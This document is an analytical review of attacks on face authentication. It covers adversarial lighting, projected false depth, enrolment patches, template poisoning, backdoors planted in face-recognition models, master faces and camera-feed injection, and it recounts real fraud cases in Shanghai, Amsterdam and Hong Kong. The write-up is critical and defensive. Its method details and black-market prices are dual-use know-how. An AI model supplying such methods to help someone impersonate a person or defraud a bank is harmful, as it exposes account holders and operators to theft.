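For the physical test, the researchers printed the pictures, lit them with a lamp of adjustable colour, photographed them with a phone on a tripod and ran the photographs through the models on a computer. Under ordinary light, the liveness model accepted 7% of the prints. Under the calculated colours, and at the best combination of distance and angle, it accepted 96%, and the researchers reported an 88% success rate against the whole pipeline. If that rate follows their written definition, it covers only images that had already passed the first two stages, so at most about 84%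 of all photographs got through.

Searches on different pictures often ended at similar colours. The researchers picked three and took 100 photographs with each colour in each of two positions. The best colour passed the whole pipeline 87% of the time in the better position and 42% in the other. An attacker with a copy of a model could therefore search once and reuse the colour with photographs of other victims, at any door running the same model.

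None of these models was a commercial product. The liveness model, CDCN++, is well known in research, and the matcher was a free software library. The main experiments used recordings of only 50 people, and the researchers chose the framing, letting the face fill the picture.

### The same light on two commercial products

Cao and colleagues then tried coloured light on the liveness checks of two companies, which they call A and B. They took 500 photographs of prints under coloured light, choosing the colour, distance and angles at random. Company A's check accepted 53 of the photographs (10.6%), and Company B's accepted 16 (3.2%).

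The researchers didn't tune the colours for the commercial products because the search needed thousands of queries for each image, and commercial services limit or charge for that many. The 96% therefore comes from colours fitted to the model under attack, in the best position, while the 10.6% and 3.2% are averages over arbitrary colours and positions. Fitted colours might have done much better on the products, but nobody has tested this.

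The products also restricted which photographs reached the liveness model. The researchers mention a requirement that the photograph include the area around the face, which can show the edge of the paper and expose the fake. Company B's product was very sensitive to lighting and often refused pictures taken in coloured light before the liveness model had judged them. The researchers describe their 500 photographs as "valid". If that excludes pictures refused at this earlier step, the success rate per attempt was lower still.

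The test also lacks a comparison with ordinary light. Company B's 3.2% is below the 7% of plain prints that fooled the research model, and Company A's 10.6% isn't far above it. Some of the accepted photographs might have passed without coloured light, so the figures are better evidence that both products accept some prints than that AdvColor works on these products. The industry workers the team surveyed still rated the attack highly threatening.

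### DepthFake: giving a flat photograph a false shape

A depth camera ought to stop any flat print, whatever the lighting. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *DepthFake*, attacked the most common kind of depth camera in face authentication, which projects a fixed pattern of infrared dots and measures how far each dot shifts. For one dot, the distance to the surface is

d = (d_ref × L × f) / (L × f − d_ref × Δx)

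where Δx is the shift of the dot compared with its position on a surface at a known distance d_ref, L is the gap between the projector and the camera, and f is the camera's focal length. A dot that hasn't shifted lies at distance d_ref. The manufacturer fixes everything in the formula except Δx.

The calculation is correct only if the shape of the surface caused the shift. But a second projector can project dots that are already shifted, so a flat sheet of paper produces the measurements of a face. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate the depth of the victim's face from a single photograph, converted the estimate into a pattern of shifted dots and projected the pattern onto a print.

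Many systems also judge liveness from the colour image. To pass that check, the researchers altered the print, keeping each small change that raised the liveness score the software returned. They then had to line up the false depth with the printed face.

The tests covered commercial software from Tencent, Baidu and 3DiVi, running on a laptop with a commercial depth camera. Of the 50 victims, 40 came from public face datasets and 10 were volunteers. The figures below are shares of video frames that passed the liveness check.

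| Software | Depth check only, all victims | Depth and colour checks, all victims | Depth and colour checks, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud | 73.3% | 55.5% | 72.5% |
| Baidu Cloud | 68.8% | 48.0% | 61.1% |
| 3DiVi | 96.0% | 68.5% | 78.1% |

The volunteers were easier to imitate because some of the dataset photographs were poor. In an end-to-end test of all three products with ten users, every attack that passed the liveness check also passed the matcher.

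When Wu and colleagues raised both of Tencent's liveness thresholds from 0.4 to 0.8, the attack success rate against the volunteers fell from 71.3% to 47.5%. They don't report how many genuine users the stricter setting would have turned away.

The team also attacked a finished access control device from Baidu, a type they say is used at airports, metro stations and banks in China. An ordinary photograph failed, but DepthFake succeeded in an average of 61% of frames across ten victims, ranging from 45.5% to 82%. The longest run of consecutive accepted frames was between 6 and 26, depending on the victim, so requiring a few accepted frames in a row would not have stopped the attack.

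This is strong evidence that a depth camera alone is not a sufficient defence, but the attack is hard to carry out. The attacker needs a camera of the same model to learn its dot pattern, and must block the device's own projector and align a second projector and a large print right beside the device. That seems conceivable at an unguarded office door at night, but hard to do anywhere with people around. The colour part of the attack also relied on liveness scores, which a finished device may not reveal.

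The researchers didn't test the iPhone, and their results don't carry over to it directly. Face ID takes an infrared image as well as a depth map, and Wu and colleagues say their attack would have to be extended to cover liveness checks that combine the two.

### Ghost Attack: a reflected face

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, proposed a method that needs no calculation against any model. They borrowed a nineteenth-century stage illusion, Pepper's Ghost, in which a sheet of angled glass reflects a hidden image while the audience looks through it. Here the glass stands between the attacker and the camera and reflects a picture of the victim, so the camera records a mixture:

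captured image = (1 − R) × attacker + R × victim

R is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9% in their set-up. If the victim's picture is as bright as the attacker's face, it contributes about a tenth as much light to the mixture as the face does. If the picture is ten times brighter, the two contribute almost equally (0.90 against 0.91). The attack therefore depends on the screen being much brighter than the attacker's face.

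The researchers claim that the mixture defeats the matcher, the liveness check and morph detection at the same time. A morph is a blend of two people's faces made so that both can match it, and morph detectors look for signs of blending. The researchers tested only research models, which were five open-source matchers, three liveness models and four morph detectors. They trained two of the liveness models and all four morph detectors themselves. They tested no commercial products or depth-sensing cameras.

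The liveness result is weaker than it looks because the test used a face on a laptop screen in place of a living attacker, and a liveness check is supposed to reject screen images. The three models accepted these images 94%, 90% and 95% of the time with no reflection, and 94.5%, 79.5% and 89% of the time with the reflection at full strength. The models were therefore already failing without the attack, and the reflection made two of them slightly more likely to reject the images. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that tests on people would not change their conclusions, but it is hard to see how this experiment could show that.

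Impersonation of the chosen victim was also rare. At a false match rate of 1%, the matchers accepted between 0% and 7.3% of frames as the person in the reflection. That rate is 10,000 times looser than the one in a million at which current products can run. The headline figure, 32.75% of frames, is for the matcher ArcFace at a false match rate of 5%, and most of those frames matched a third person who appeared in neither picture. At a 5% rate, a stranger who wasn't trying to fool the system would match about five of 100 enrolled people.

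The morph detectors missed between 16% and 61% of the attack frames when set to flag 3% of genuine images. However, a working morph must match both faces, and the mixture almost never did. Fitzsimmons and Czajka report separate rates for the three components, so the share of frames that would pass all of them is unclear. Their work introduces a plausible new kind of input that liveness checks should be trained on, but it gives an operator little reason to expect break-ins by this method.

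### Why results on commercial products differ so much

AdvColor fell from 96% to 3.2% against commercial liveness checks, but other laboratory attacks still get past them. DepthFake is one, and Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe another in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*. They calculated the shape and colouring of a partial mask on research models, printed it in 3D and stuck it to the attacker's face. Because the mask has real depth and sits on a living person, it doesn't look flat to depth and infrared cameras, as a printed patch does.

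The team tried 50 pairs of attackers and victims, and four commercial liveness services accepted the wearers in 41 to 48 of them. Most of what the camera recorded was a live face, which makes the result less surprising. The researchers give no figure for an ordinary mask of the same kind.

Their results on complete systems are more informative, because there the attacker had to both pass the liveness check and match the victim. The targets were two popular phones and two access control systems, all unnamed. Without any tuning to these products, the attack succeeded for 23 of 50 pairs on one device and for 6, 7 and 3 of 10 pairs on the other three, which is about half of all pairs.

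Two of the authors were interns at RealAI, the company behind the 2021 phone demonstration, and others have ties to it. But unlike the earlier publicity, this paper gives the number of pairs and the result for each device, and it makes RealAI's claim to have unlocked commercial phones more believable.

Much of the difference between these studies seems to come from what the attackers could learn in advance. For DepthFake, they had the right camera and the software's liveness scores. For AdvColor's commercial test, they had no copies of the models and too few queries, and used random colours. Cao and colleagues found a similar drop between two research models. Two of their reusable colours fooled the original model 95% and 83% of the time in the best physical tests, but 31.6% and 10.5% of the time when applied digitally to pictures for a second model. The tests differ in other ways too, but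 a colour fitted to one liveness model evidently works much less well on another.

Yang and colleagues had no such access either and still did well, so access can't be the whole explanation. Their attack may transfer better because the calculation keeps the mask close to the shape and colouring of a real face, and because the mask doesn't have to hide the edges of a sheet of paper. The attack also takes more effort, since each victim requires a new mask.

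Low success rates still matter if the attacker can try again. Suppose a bank allows five attempts at a selfie check, and each has an independent 10.6% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.894^5, or about 43%. At 3.2% per attempt, it is about 15%. Real attempts with the same print wouldn't be independent, because a print that fails once may fail every time. But a fraudster at home can change the lighting, the angle and the photograph between attempts, and move on to another victim when the bank locks the account.

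## Attacks through enrolment and faces that match many people

Most of the attacks described so far need a new photograph, and often a new print or mask, for each victim, which limits the damage. Suppose the preparation costs $5,000 and each hijacked bank account yields $1,000. An attacker who opens one account loses money, but one who opens twenty with the same preparation makes $15,000, even if the attack fails against hundreds of others. At an office door, a single success might let a whole group in for months. A reusable attack with a low success rate can therefore be worse for an operator than a reliable one that works only once.

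An attacker can get this reuse by corrupting a stored face or the software that reads it, or by finding a face that resembles many people's. The evidence is strongest for corrupted enrolment, which researchers have carried out on commercial devices.

### One enrolled face that matches several people

An employee who wears an adversarial patch while enrolling at the office door can shift the stored embedding towards those of several accomplices. The employee and the accomplices can then all match that record with bare faces. Only the enrolment looks suspicious, and a liveness check at the door will not stop the accomplices later, because they are live people showing their own faces.

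The team behind DepthFake tested this idea in 2024. Wu, Cheng and colleagues, in *UniID*, calculated the patch in much the same way as attackers calculate eyeglass patterns, but aimed it at the average of the accomplices' embeddings. The attack succeeds only if every accomplice scores above the threshold, so it gets harder with each person added:

| Target | One accomplice | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
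| Six open models, full access, digital images (average) | 99.1% | 87.1% | 69.4% |
| Three open models, no access, digital images (average) | 96% | 70.7% | 33.7% |
| Face++, digital images | 81% | 45% | 20% |
| ArcSoft, digital images | 86% | 27% | 12% |
| Face++, printed patch | 87% | 41% | 2% or less |
| ArcSoft, printed patch | 86% | 47% | 2% or less |

Twenty volunteers took part in the tests with printed patches. For the digital tests, the researchers picked accomplices who already resembled the insider and one another from datasets of 5,749 and 10,177 people. A real insider has far fewer possible accomplices. In an early trial with ten accomplices drawn at random, the attack worked for 10 of the 45 possible pairs and 4 of the 120 possible trios, even with full access to the model. It therefore looks realistic for an insider to admit one or two chosen people, but not a large group.

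The insider also has to enrol without anyone objecting to the patch. Wu and colleagues surveyed 52 users of face authentication. About half had enrolled by uploading a photograph at least once, and 85% said nobody had supervised them.

### A pattern that works for anyone who wears it

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, developed an attack called FIBA, in which an insider enrols wearing a printed pattern over the eye region. Anybody who later wears a copy of the pattern can match the insider's record. The insider doesn't need to know the accomplices, and could sell copies to strangers.

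The attack works because matchers rely heavily on the eyes and nose. Chen and colleagues found that covering those areas in pictures of two strangers already makes their embeddings more alike. The pattern then puts the same features in both pictures. If x_i is a face from a sample of strangers, v is the insider's face and ⊕ p means "wearing the pattern", the search is to

choose p to maximise the average of cos(E(x_i ⊕ p), E(v ⊕ p)) over the sample.

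This is much easier than making a stranger resemble an undisguised insider. The largest gap was on an open model that the researchers had not used to calculate the pattern, where FIBA succeeded in 97.8% of cases and a conventional patch worn only by the attacker succeeded in 0.2%.

In the physical tests, five people played insiders and five others played attackers, which gave 25 pairs per product. The first five products below are face recognition services, and the last three are finished devices with liveness checks.

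| Product | Successful pairs | Successful pairs when the attacker also wore a face mask |
|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 24 of 25 | not tested |
| Face++ | 24 of 25 | not tested |
| Alibaba | 14 of 25 | not tested |
| Tencent | 8 of 25 | not tested |
| Huawei | 2 of 25 | not tested |
| Hikvision device | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| SenseTime device | 13 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| MoreDian device | 5 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

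Chen and colleagues give the SenseTime result as 42%, but 13 of 25 is 52%. On the devices, attackers could adjust the position of the pattern up to three times. An attempt counted as a success only if the device identified the attacker as the one insider, out of five, who had enrolled with that pattern, so the devices weren't just accepting anyone with covered eyes. The face masks made the attack easier by hiding the rest of the attacker's own features. All three manufacturers advertise recognition of people in masks, and this convenience seems to weaken security considerably.

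These are among the best results for any attack on finished products, but the attack needs a willing insider, who can already hold a door open or lend out a badge. Corrupted enrolment also lets accomplices in at any hour without the insider there, until somebody deletes the record. However, it leaves evidence, since the log records every entry under the insider's name and the enrolment picture shows the pattern. FIBA has a further drawback for the insider, who is also supposed to wear the pattern when using the door.

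### Drawing a stored face towards the attacker

An attacker with no access to the original enrolment may be able to exploit systems that update a user's stored data after successful logins, as Face ID does. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, in *Biometric Backdoors*, studied an attacker who has one photograph of the victim and can stand in front of the camera. The attacker wears glasses designed by calculation to make the system only just accept the attacker as the victim, and the system stores the resulting image. Each stored image widens the range of faces the system will accept, so the next pair of glasses can disguise the attacker less. Eventually the system accepts the attacker without glasses. It also still accepts the victim, who therefore has no reason to re-enrol.

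How quickly the attack works depends on how the system uses the stored images. Suppose, for simplicity, that faces lie along a line. Ten stored images of the victim sit at 0, the system accepts anything within a distance of 1.0, and the attacker's bare face is at 1.8. The attacker puts on glasses that move their face to 0.9, and the system stores that image. If the system compares new faces with the closest stored image, it now accepts anything up to 1.9, including the attacker's bare face. If it compares them with the average of the stored images, the average has moved only to 0.08, and the attacker needs many more visits.

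Lovisotto and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims. The ranges below cover three open models to which the attacker had full access. An attack counted as successful if the system accepted more than half of the attacker's bare-faced photographs.

| How the system compares faces | After 1 stored image | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the closest stored image | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
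| With the average of the stored images | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With a learned boundary around them | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

When the attacker designed the glasses using a different model from the target system's, success after ten images fell to between 5% and 30%. In most failures, the system never accepted the glasses. Even these figures overstate the attacker's chances, because the simulated attacker could practise on the target system with other people's faces to learn what it would accept.

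The simulations also made the attack easier in other ways. The researchers added the glasses to photographs digitally, with no camera or liveness check, and set the thresholds where the models wrongly accepted between 0.9% and 3% of strangers. They didn't test Face ID. To poison an iPhone this way, an attacker would first have to pass its depth and infrared checks, by which point they would already have unlocked the phone. Poisoning lets the attacker return later without a disguise, which is more useful at an office door than on a stolen phone.

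The poisoning can also be detected, because successive false images all shift the stored data towards the attacker. Lovisotto and colleagues used this to build a detector that caught more than 99% of attacks by the second false image, at a setting that would also flag roughly 5% to 8% of genuine updates. They tested it on a system that uses the average of the stored images. In a system that uses the closest stored image, detection at the second false image may be too late, because one was often enough for the attack to succeed.

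### A trigger hidden in a purchased model

A company that buys its face recognition models usually can't inspect the data used to train them. Someone who tampers with that data can plant a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular pattern, called a trigger. For example, if many training pictures of different people contain the same small patch and are labelled with the same name, the model learns to identify anyone wearing the patch as the named person. The model performs normally on faces without the patch, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. One supplier may also serve many customers, so a single backdoor could affect them all.

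Researchers at the French defence and technology company Thales and the research institute Inria tested whether such a trigger survives a whole pipeline (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025, *SoK*). They built 20 pipelines from open models and planted a backdoor in one model at a time: the face detector, the liveness check or the matcher. One matcher learned the trigger when it appeared in only one of every 2,000 training images, but not when it appeared in one of every 10,000.

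The attack they measured resembles FIBA, in that an insider enrols with the trigger and others then wear it. Their survival rate is the product of three shares, each measured among the faces that passed the step before:

survival rate = share detected × share accepted as live × share matched.

These are some of the results for one pipeline:

| Model with the backdoor | Trigger | Detected | Accepted as live | Matched | Survival rate |
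|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face detector | Wave pattern across the face | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Liveness check | Wave pattern across the face | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Matcher | Wave pattern across the face | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Matcher | Small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| None (FIBA) | FIBA pattern | 97.6% | 24.9% | 97.1% | 23.6% |

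The backdoor in the detector makes it misplace the eyes and mouth, so the alignment step tilts the face. The liveness check and the matcher were unmodified, but the liveness check accepted nearly all of these distorted faces, and the matcher gave them such similar embeddings that different people matched. An operator who examined only the matcher would not find the cause.

The survival rates should be read with caution. Le Roux and colleagues report that the unmodified liveness model in this pipeline rejected 96% of ordinary live faces. Either that figure is a misprint or the model was unusable in this pipeline. If the figure is correct, the low rates for patches are weak evidence of how a real product would perform, and a working liveness check might let more patches through, since the wearers are live people. With a quality check in front of the liveness model, the survival rate for a patch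 trigger was 51.3%. The wave pattern was a digital overlay that would be hard to wear.

The researchers also tested a physical trigger, an ordinary beige sticky note, with ten people and a backdoored matcher. About 70% of attempts succeeded when the pictures being compared were taken on the same day, but only about 20% did when they were taken on different days. The lower figure is more relevant to an attacker who arrives some time after the insider enrols. The researchers did not test any commercial system.

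A backdoored liveness check may be the most valuable to a fraudster because it needs no insider. Tested alone, backdoored liveness models accepted at least 99.9% of fake faces that carried the trigger. A fraudster could add the trigger to a photograph of any customer of a bank that used such a model, as long as the photograph still matched the customer. The survival rates don't show whether it would, because they count matches between different people.

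### Master faces

A master face is an image made to match as many people as possible, so the attacker needs neither an insider nor a photograph of any victim. The attack relies on embeddings being unevenly spread. A face in the middle of a crowded region falls within the match threshold of more people than a typical face does.

In 2020, Huy Nguyen and colleagues generated faces that match many people. The early results attracted a lot of attention because they suggested that an attacker could succeed more often than the false match rate (FMR) would predict, without knowing anything about the victims. But *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik and Hwang, 2026) reports that several later studies found the faces worked only on outdated matchers and did no better than random faces on modern ones. Le Roux and colleagues had little success even when they trained a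 backdoor for this purpose. Their triggers matched at most 15.2% of other people's faces, and worked best on matchers that had learned their ordinary task poorly.

Paik and Hwang revived the attack by assuming that the attacker can buy the same commercial matcher that the target uses. Many companies rent a matcher from a cloud provider, and their choice of provider is often public. The attacker submits pairs of unrelated photographs and records the similarity scores. With enough scores, the attacker can work out the relative positions of the embeddings, much as one could redraw a map from a table of distances between cities. The reconstruction may be rotated, but regions with many embeddings remain crowded. The attacker then chooses a few points that together match as many faces as possible and generates a face image for each. The queries cost about $100 on Amazon's Rekognition service.

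The table gives the share of 10,572 people who matched at least one of the attacker's images, with the FMR set at 1 in 10,000. ElasticFace is an open model.

| Images tried | Amazon, random faces | Amazon, master faces | ElasticFace, random faces | ElasticFace, master faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055% | 0.158% | 0.055% | 0.445% |
| 10 | 0.111% | 0.328% | 0.111% | 0.788% |
| 30 | 0.332% | 1.039% | 0.331% | 2.197% |

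Master faces match more people than random faces do on modern matchers, about three times as many on Amazon's service and seven or eight times as many on ElasticFace. The paper's headline factor of 9.5 comes from a stricter setting, a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and is based on about ten matched faces at most. Only part of the gain depends on buying access to the matcher, since thirty master faces calculated on a different model still matched 0.568% of people on Amazon's service, against 0.332% for random faces.

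The improvement is real but starts from a very low base. All the tests used digital images with no liveness check, and none targeted a deployed system.

### One face against 1,000 accounts

Suppose an attacker has a face that matches 1% of enrolled people, and tries it once on each of 1,000 bank accounts. The expected number of matches is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^1000 = 99.996%.

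If an attacker tries the same face once on each of 1,000 accounts, a lockout after five failures never triggers, because no account has more than one. The bank can stop this only by comparing login attempts across accounts, for instance by checking how many come from one device or show the same face. The attacker also needs all 1,000 usernames and can't choose which accounts open.

However, the figure of 1% is very generous. On Amazon's service at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, reaching it took 30 master faces together. Five faces matched 0.158%, or about 0.03% each, so one of them would match 0.3 accounts in 1,000 on average. It would have about a 27% chance of matching at least one, compared with about 10% for a random face. If the liveness check also accepts only 5% of prints, the expected number of opened accounts falls to about 0.016, or about one for every 60 such campaigns.

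The office door is more exposed if it compares each face with every employee's. With 1,000 employees and the same FMR, five master faces would match somebody about 79% of the time, before any liveness check. But five random faces would match somebody about 42% of the time, so a door with that setting is insecure even against ordinary strangers. At an FMR of one in a million, five random faces would succeed about 0.5% of the time. Paik and Hwang didn't test master faces at a setting that strict.

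## False video fed in behind the camera, and the fraud on record

Master faces and many of the strongest adversarial attacks have so far fooled matchers only as digital images. To use such an image at an office door, an attacker has to print it or show it on a screen, and it may no longer work once a camera has captured it. A fraudster applying to a bank from a phone can sometimes bypass the camera and feed the image in as data. Criminals have been doing this since 2018, but the recorded cases involve animated photographs, face swaps and blended portraits, and none is known to have used a calculated adversarial pattern.

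### How an injection attack replaces the camera's picture

When a banking app needs a selfie, it requests camera frames from the phone's operating system. If someone has altered the phone, another program can supply frames from a prepared video in the usual format, and the app receives these in place of the applicant's face. The fraudster only needs to control their own phone and doesn't have to break into the bank's servers or tamper with its network.

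The false picture can also enter after the liveness check. Wang, Luo and Lau report in *The Living Dead*, a 2023 conference talk, that in most mobile apps the phone checks liveness and then sends the bank's server one to three still images for matching. Sending a whole video would take about a hundred times as many images, and users with a poor signal might have to repeat every gesture. But a fraudster who controls the phone can replace the still images before the phone sends them. The liveness check and the matcher then judge different pictures, even though both may be working as designed.

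The weakness belongs mainly to apps that run their own face check on a customer's device, so Face ID is much less exposed.

### What is left for the liveness check to detect

Most cues that give away a presentation attack, such as the texture of paper, come from photographing something a second time. An injected picture has none of these cues, and if the fraudster has an original image file of the victim, it is a real photograph of a live person. Wang, Luo and Lau found that some services run a second check on the server to catch scanned or re-photographed pictures, but that it fails against original files because they lack those cues.

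Many apps ask the user to blink, nod or turn their head, since a still photograph can't. Software that animates photographs can supply simple movements. A real-time face swap is more capable, because the fraudster performs the gesture in front of a real camera while the software replaces their face with the victim's, frame by frame. The app receives the right movement at about the right time.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, discusses LiveBugger, an assessment of commercial liveness services. The assessment found that leading services often checked whether the user had performed the correct action but did less to verify where the video came from, which allowed high bypass rates. According to the survey, remote account opening and account recovery are the most exposed, because a liveness check may be the only barrier against someone with stolen identity details.

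Gestures can still help. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) compared them in 108 live sessions, some with genuine users and some with real-time face swaps. Randomly chosen gestures improved detection overall, but the benefit varied between attack set-ups, and some gestures helped little or not at all. The attackers also took longer to satisfy the check. This was a small proof-of-concept study, so it is weak evidence of how much a particular bank would gain.

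### Adversarial changes that never meet a lens

Injection removes most of the physical difficulties of adversarial spoofing. The attacker no longer has to prepare for changes in pose, light and printed colour, and can change every pixel directly. If x is the image and δ is the list of changes, the task becomes

choose δ to maximise cos(E(x + δ), e_target), with no pixel changed by more than ε.

The limit ε keeps the changes too small for a bank employee to notice. An attacker who expects no human review can drop it.

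In the 2016 eyeglass study, changes to the whole face succeeded every time in digital images, but they would have been too small to survive the errors of printing and scanning. An injected file avoids those errors. The app may still resize or compress the image, which can erase small changes, but it probably does so in much the same way every time, so an attacker can simulate this processing more easily than the lighting in a corridor.

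Injection also makes the results of repeated queries easier to compare, because pose and light no longer vary between attempts. The same file normally gets the same answer each time, so if the attacker alters the file and the answer changes, the alteration is normally the cause. *When AI Meets Wall Street* describes outside identity-check services as vulnerable to attacks that need only yes-or-no decisions. A lockout would still stop such attacks, unless the attacker can practise elsewhere on the same supplier's software.

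It is less clear why a fraudster would compute an adversarial perturbation. An injected photograph of the victim already passes the face matcher, so a perturbation is useful mainly against the liveness check, as in AdvColor, or against a detector trained to recognise deepfakes. If an ordinary animation or face swap also gets past those checks, the attacker doesn't need a perturbation. The fraud on record suggests that ordinary fakes have often been enough.

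### The Shanghai tax fraud

The largest recorded case began in 2018 and targeted the face recognition service of the Shanghai tax authority. According to MITRE's ATLAS, the fraudsters bought identity details and high-definition face photographs on an online black market and used them to register accounts in the tax system. They used software to turn the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, and altered phones to feed these videos to the service as if they came from the camera. Once the system had accepted the false identities, the fraudsters sent invoices to supposed clients.

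According to ATLAS, the proceeds were $77 million. Since the scheme consisted of issuing invoices, that may be their face value, which could be far more than the fraudsters kept. Wang, Luo and Lau list what appears to be the same case, a 2020 prosecution over false tax invoices going back to 2018. They also mention two young men who defeated a bank's face recognition in 2019 and created 76 fake accounts, but don't explain how.

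MITRE calls the Shanghai fraud an adversarial attack, using the term broadly for deliberate attacks on AI systems of many kinds. Its account does not suggest that the fraudsters calculated changes to exploit errors in the matcher. They had good photographs of the right people, which a matcher would be expected to accept. The case is strong evidence that injection can support a large fraud for years, but it does not show that criminals use adversarial patterns.

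The tools later became cheap. Wang, Luo and Lau found black-market sellers offering a prepared phone for $250, software with training videos for $300, and a victim's identity document with good photographs for $5. At those prices, attempts in the names of 50 people would cost $800, or $16 each. None of these purchases requires knowledge of machine learning.

### 47 accounts at ABN AMRO

In May 2024, the Dutch finance minister answered a parliamentary question about a news story in which criminals copied people's faces to steal from their bank accounts. In *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën* (De Vree and Van Weyenberg, 2024), he replied that the incident had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank. The following year, a man in the Netherlands opened dozens of accounts in other people's names at ABN AMRO, one of the country's largest banks.

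The bank asked applicants to photograph an identity document and take a selfie. Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports the prosecution's case that the man passed this check with doctored images of his own face. Some of the identity documents came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent copies when asked.

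The fraud was discovered because one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie showing a man's face. The bank then investigated and found the other accounts. The defendant said he knew nothing about deepfakes. He claimed he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that somebody else had taken over his computer remotely and produced the images. But investigators had found several of the photographs and documents on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts.

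Reports of the trial in March 2026 put the number of accounts at 46, but Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026) puts it at 47, all opened in 2025. The Amsterdam court convicted him on 17 June and sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, as the prosecutors had requested. They had also asked for €6,240 in compensation to the bank, but the court awarded just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026).

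That is less than €300 per account, but the figure probably understates the harm. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) reports that the scheme ran for months and that criminals used the accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud. Callers in this kind of fraud pose as bank staff and persuade people to move their money, and an account in a stranger's name gives them somewhere to receive it.

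The man may not have acted alone. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* reports that police arrested a second suspect on 28 October 2026 over accounts opened with false identity documents and digital tricks. The broadcaster doesn't name the bank, but it mentions a co-suspect sentenced in June to two and a half years, which fits the ABN AMRO case.

*Deepfake Bank Fraud*, an analysis by Brightside, which sells security training, notes that public reports don't establish whether the man injected the false selfies or uploaded them. He could also have shown them to the camera on a screen. Brightside describes the images as face swaps that merged his features with the photograph on each stolen document. That would explain how a selfie recognisable as a man could match a woman's document.

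A simple calculation shows why such a blend can work. Suppose the fraudster's embedding is (1, 0), the victim's is (0, 1), so the two faces score 0 against each other, and the threshold is 0.60. A blended picture with the embedding (1, 1) scores 1/√2, or 0.71, against both, and the matcher accepts it as either person. The embedding of a real blend isn't always halfway between the two, and the reflected mixtures in Ghost Attack almost never matched both people. But face-swap software aligns the eyes, nose and mouth of the two faces, whereas a reflection in a sheet of glass doesn't.

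### Blended portraits in Hong Kong

Police in Hong Kong have reported several frauds that used the same idea, and some of them altered the identity document instead of the selfie. RTHK's *Police bust first deepfake-powered fraud case* (2023) describes the territory's first known case, in 2023, in which people used face-swapping software and lost identity cards to apply for loans online. SCMP's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025) describes a second group that opened bank accounts by replacing the photographs on lost cards with deepfakes that included the fraudsters' own features. In June 2026, the Hong Kong government told legislators that police had launched an operation in October 2025 against a syndicate that had done much the same.

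| Arrests announced | People arrested | What the group obtained |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 6 | HK$200,000 in loans, from dozens of attempts |
| April 2025 | 8 | About 30 accounts from 44 applications, according to Brightside |
| October 2025 | 23 | 19 bank accounts, and loans and credit cards involving about HK$220,000 |

The Hong Kong newspaper SCMP reported 22 arrests in October 2025, probably in the same operation, and put the money allegedly laundered at more than HK$190 million (US$24.4 million). The loans and cards came to about US$28,000. If both figures describe the same syndicate, the accounts were worth far more for moving criminal money than for borrowing. The syndicate arrested in October operated between September 2024 and April 2025, so its case may overlap with the April one, and adding the rows together could count some of the same fraud twice.

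If the portrait on an altered card already contains the fraudster's features, the fraudster can submit an unaltered selfie. The face is live and the camera is real, so even perfect detection of injected video would find nothing wrong. The false input is the reference picture, as in the attacks on enrolment, and the bank has to catch it by examining the document or comparing it with an official record. According to SCMP, the group uploaded selfies along with the altered cards, but it is not clear whether the selfies were altered too.

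### Tests of phone apps and the kits inside them

Many banks buy their face check as a software kit from a supplier and build it into their app, so one weak kit can expose many banks. Wang, Luo and Lau examined 18 such kits for Android phones and found that 11 were insecure in design or implementation. These kits appeared mainly in financial apps, and most of the financial apps the researchers identified contained an insecure one.

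The failures were mostly ordinary software mistakes. Some kits let the phone set which gestures were required or what score counted as live, so whoever controlled the phone could weaken the test. Others encrypted the result of the liveness check but didn't securely tie it to the picture that had passed. The researchers blame the suppliers for offering insecure options, and also the developers who built the kits into apps carelessly. In one case, the flaw came from an integration library meant to help financial apps use a kit safely.

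The attackers needed only a photograph of the victim and full control of a phone, without a deepfake or a calculated pattern. A better neural network would not have fixed these kits, because the attacker could keep the false picture from reaching the liveness model at all. Even someone who has never used face recognition can be a victim, because a fraudster can set up the service in their name.

The situation had not obviously improved by 2026. *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* (Laskov, 2026) summarises an eight-month study by the security researchers Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo, released in November. They tested eight banking and fintech apps and five biometric kits on Android, looking for ways to get past them with deepfakes and synthetic identities. At least one technique worked against every app and every kit.

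The result is striking for such recent products, but "at least one technique" can cover very different weaknesses. Laskov doesn't report success rates, how long each bypass took or which techniques worked against each product. A method that needs weeks of expert work on one app is a smaller problem than one a criminal can buy ready-made. The study is good evidence that none of these products was secure against a skilled attacker who controls the phone, but weaker evidence of how often fraud succeeds.

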